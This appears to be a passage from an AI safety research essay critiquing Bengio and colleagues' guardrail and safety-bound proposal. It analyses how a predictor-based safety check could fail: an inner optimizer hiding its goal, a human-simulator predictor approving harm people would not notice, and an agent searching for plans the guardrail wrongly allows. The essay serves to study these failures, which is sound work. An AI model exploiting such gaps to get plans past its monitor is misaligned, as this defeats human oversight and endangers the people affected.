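Proposition 4.14 says that the trained Predictor will be cautious. This follows from the assumption that Q comes close to P_n on nearly all queries in use. Q differs from P_n by more than ρ/2 whenever it fails, and such differences become rare under that assumption, so failures do too.

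The truth does not appear in the proof. An answer can be wrong because Q is far from P_n or because P_n is far from the truth, and epistemic caution limits only the first kind of error.

The guarantee also allows failures on rare queries. Bengio and colleagues compare these queries to untested conditions where an established scientific theory turns out to be wrong. An agent that searches through many plans could find such cases. If Q fails on one query in 100,000 and the agent tries a million plans, it will find about ten on which Q is wrongly confident, and approving even one of them could cause harm.

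In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio compared this kind of search to a jailbreak, in which a user finds wording that gets past a model's safeguards. He proposed that the system should also estimate how reliable each answer is, and reject requests when the estimated reliability is low. Developers could train the agent and the safety check together, so that training doesn't push the agent towards plans on which the check is unreliable. These are sensible protections against errors in Q, but they would not catch an error in P_n, because a Predictor that matched P_n exactly would have no approximation error.

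### Knowledge that never reaches language

Bengio and colleagues concede that a network's internal representations could contain beliefs that the Explainer cannot put into statements. The network might also have computed a conclusion in its hidden layers without using it in its answers. Neither possibility violates epistemic caution, which depends only on how the Predictor's answers compare with P_n.

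Much of this hidden knowledge could be harmless. If part of the network has determined whether a proof is valid but the predictor still gives it a 60% chance of being valid, a mathematician loses some help. The dangerous case is an *inner optimizer*, a process within the network that pursues its own goal. It might produce sensible explanations while lowering the predictor's risk estimates for plans that serve that goal.

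Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to appear in the Explainer's statements, where people can inspect it, or make Q differ from P_n on many safety questions in a coordinated way, or both. The training objective penalizes such differences, and they expect networks with the combination of errors this would require to be very rare.

Their reply relies on how the system uses explanations. Suppose the Explainer proposes that a robot arm will lift the diamond and then drop it into a thief's bag. If Q gives the first step a 95% chance, and the second a 95% chance given the first, the probability of both is about 90%. Also giving the theft a 2% chance would be inconsistent. To hide the theft, Q would have to give at least one step too low a probability, which might conflict with other evidence.

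Fornasiere and colleagues call this a bottleneck because predictions have to pass through causal explanations that people can read. They expect this to make unstated preferences harder to hide, which is plausible for a process whose goal requires false answers about particular events. But the Explainer might still omit the robot arm, and developers would then have to rely on other explanations, or on the Predictor's direct answer, to reveal the inconsistency.

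A human simulator could avoid both kinds of detection without having any goal. Its explanations would contain no plot, because they would be the ones a careful person would give, and its probabilities could be consistent with one another. Looking for hidden goals would therefore not be enough to find it.

### How the guardrail decides

The *guardrail* is a check that uses the Predictor to estimate the harm from releasing an answer or allowing an action. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin:

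1. The Predictor estimates that the procedure has a 55% chance of working.
2. Before releasing this number, the system asks the Predictor how likely harm is if the user receives it. In the example, the answer is 30%.
3. The system also asks how likely the same harm is if it releases nothing.
4. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead.

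Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds:

increase = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | release nothing)

Here H is the harmful event and logit means the log-odds of a probability. Raising the risk from 1% without an answer to 30% with one would increase the log-odds by about 3.7. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α, which the designers choose. They can set α lower to allow for errors in Q.

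This comparison assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. In a medical emergency, withholding an answer could cause harm, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. They also exclude harm from deliberate misuse and from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the system releases 500 answers, and each adds 0.01 to the log-odds of the same disaster. If the effects add, they raise a 0.1% risk to about 13%, although no single answer looks dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over a whole deployment. They have to assume that a guardrail using P_n itself would stay below this limit, because checking individual answers doesn't guarantee it.

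In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that the same network would answer both the user's question and the question used for the guardrail. This avoids training a second system, but the same mistake can affect both answers. If the network interprets "the diamond is safe" to mean that people would judge it safe, it may interpret "the plan causes harm" to mean that people would judge it harmful.

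### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with releasing nothing at all. They calculate this increase using P_n. Their main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose we set a network's weights at random an enormous number of times and grouped the resulting Predictors into *bands*, each covering a narrow range of training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

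If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is little more than this multiplication. The limit holds in every band, so it also holds for the average over all the bands that training might reach.

This bound applies throughout training, including before Q gets close to P_n. Its practical value depends on whether C_bad and R_shell are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together.

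Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to approve 100 harmful messages to each. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10^−20,000. They say that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

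They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so nothing in the objective directly favors the mistakes that would lead to H. The dangerous share could increase only if danger happened to be correlated with something training does favor, such as fitting the data or giving consistent answers.

In the interview, Bengio described the result as protection against anything that a randomly initialized network could achieve only with extraordinary luck. The theorem needs more than this comparison suggests, because R_shell also covers the extremely rare random networks that predict well. Most random networks are harmless because they are incompetent, so their harmlessness is little evidence of how many competent ones are dangerous.

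Researchers could test whether R_shell is small by collecting networks with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none would not prove it. Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt their assumption about C_bad. If Q approaches P_n, and a guardrail using P_n would be safe, then the trained system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not address what happens before that limit, and it still depends on P_n recognizing harm.

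### When many mistakes have one cause

A human simulator's mistakes aren't aimed at causing harm, but they occur together wherever people would be fooled. In the chatbot example, suppose each message looks harmless to clinicians, but the messages together gradually make users ill. A simulator of the clinicians' judgement could approve all 10,000 messages because it applies the same rule to each one, which is to answer as the clinicians would.

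If one Predictor in 1,000 in a band followed this rule, and the messages would fool the clinicians every time, at least one in 1,000 would make all the mistakes. If one short rule can produce every mistake the harm requires, the number of mistakes doesn't show that the combination is rare.

Bengio and colleagues allow for something similar in an appendix, where they say their argument for rarity can fail if dangerous changes to the Predictor hardly affect its loss and many Predictors have those changes. Whether the human simulator fits this description depends first on what "harm" means in P_n.

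If P_n has the intended meaning, the simulator's mistakes are deviations from the target, so its loss is positive. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions substantial weight, which should make these mistakes easier to correct. But if only one safety question in 10,000 involves a plan that fools people, the simulator could get all of those questions wrong with little effect on the average loss. Developers also can't calculate P_n, so training has to detect mistakes through conflicts with records and inconsistencies, and a good simulator may produce few of either.

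In this case, C_bad could be large even though training doesn't reward causing harm. Training still favours a detailed model of human judgement, because the system needs one to explain what people say. Suppose simulators were one in a billion of the random networks in a band, but one in ten of the networks that training produced there. C_bad would then have to be at least 100 million. The theorem would still hold, but a bound of 10% would offer little reassurance.

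If "harm" in P_n means "people would judge that harm occurred", the bound measures danger by that judgement rather than by actual harm, and a predictor that simulates human judgement may count as safe under the theorem.

Such a guardrail would still be worth having. If an agent proposed 50 harmful plans and people would recognize the harm in 45 of them, a simulator of their judgement could block those 45 but would let the other five through. The danger would grow if the agent learned which plans got approved, because its search would then favor plans like those five, which was the original problem with the SmartVault.

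### Two readings of "harm"

In Appendix C.4 of their paper, Bengio and colleagues address the worry that the meaning of a truth latent might drift. They expect dangerous changes of meaning to be rare, and they also say uncertainty about meaning should make the guardrail stricter. If one plausible reading of a question implies danger, that reading should raise the estimated risk.

Bengio likewise said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if a description of harm has several interpretations, the system's probability will move away from 0 and 1, and the guardrail will probably reject the request. He regards this as an advantage over approaches that need a mathematical definition of harm.

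A simplified example shows when this works. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with a harm probability above 5%, instead of comparing log-odds. An agent proposes a plan that would probably injure people in a way they would never trace back to it. Under the direct reading, "the plan causes harm" has a probability of 90%. Under the simulator's reading, "people would judge that the plan causes harm", it has a probability of 2%. If w is the weight on the direct reading, the posterior is

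P_n(harm) = w × 0.90 + (1 − w) × 0.02

The decision then depends on how much weight the direct reading keeps:

| Weight on the direct reading | Estimated probability of harm | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | Block |
| 10% | 11% | Block |
| 1% | 2.9% | Allow |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | Allow |

At 30%, the guardrail works as Bengio and colleagues intend. The model doesn't have to identify the right reading, because a serious doubt is enough to block the plan. Epistemic caution also helps here, since answering 2.9% when the posterior is 28% would count as a failure at ρ = 0.1. At 1%, the posterior is 2.9%, so the guardrail would allow the plan even with a perfectly trained Predictor.

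The decision changes when the weight on the direct reading falls below about 3.4%. Under a description-length prior, an advantage of only about five bits for the simulator's reading is enough to cause this. In Christiano's invented example, the simulator's advantage was 9,000 bits. If the data didn't distinguish the readings, even a small difference in description length could therefore remove the doubt that the guardrail relies on.

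A stricter threshold helps only a little. If the simulator's reading gives a plan almost no chance of harm, halving the threshold lets the guardrail tolerate about one more bit of advantage for that reading. To tolerate 20 bits, it would have to block even plans with a harm probability of about one in a million, and few useful actions are safer than that.

More precise wording may not help either. Designers could define harm as "an injury, even if nobody ever discovers its cause". But a model that treated every factual question as a question about human judgement would estimate how likely people would be to judge that such an injury had occurred, and it could still answer 2%.

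Another option is to replace the average with the bound on harm proposed in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which uses the worst prediction among all theories whose posterior probability is above a cutoff. If each reading counts as a theory and the cutoff is 0.5%, a direct reading with a weight of 1% is still included. The guardrail would then use that reading's 90% estimate and block the plan.

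The 2024 paper also proves that evidence is unlikely to eliminate the true theory. For any δ, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. If the direct reading starts at 1% and δ is 10%, its weight has at least a 90% chance of staying at or above 0.1%, however much data arrives. A cutoff below 0.1% would then keep it in consideration.

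This protection is stronger than averaging, but it depends on the direct reading having a reasonable prior. If that reading starts 1,000 bits behind, the cutoff would have to be absurdly small to include it. The critics' objection to considering several definitions of harm also applies here, since some readings above the cutoff might treat harmless actions as dangerous.

*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* studied ways to get correct answers from existing language models without giving them correct labels. In realistic datasets, other consistent features may be more prominent than the truth, so a method can find one of those instead. The study tried combining several candidate predictors in the hope that one would track the truth, but this only partly solved the problem. A guardrail must also give the right candidate enough weight to block a plan, even though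 nobody knows which one is right.
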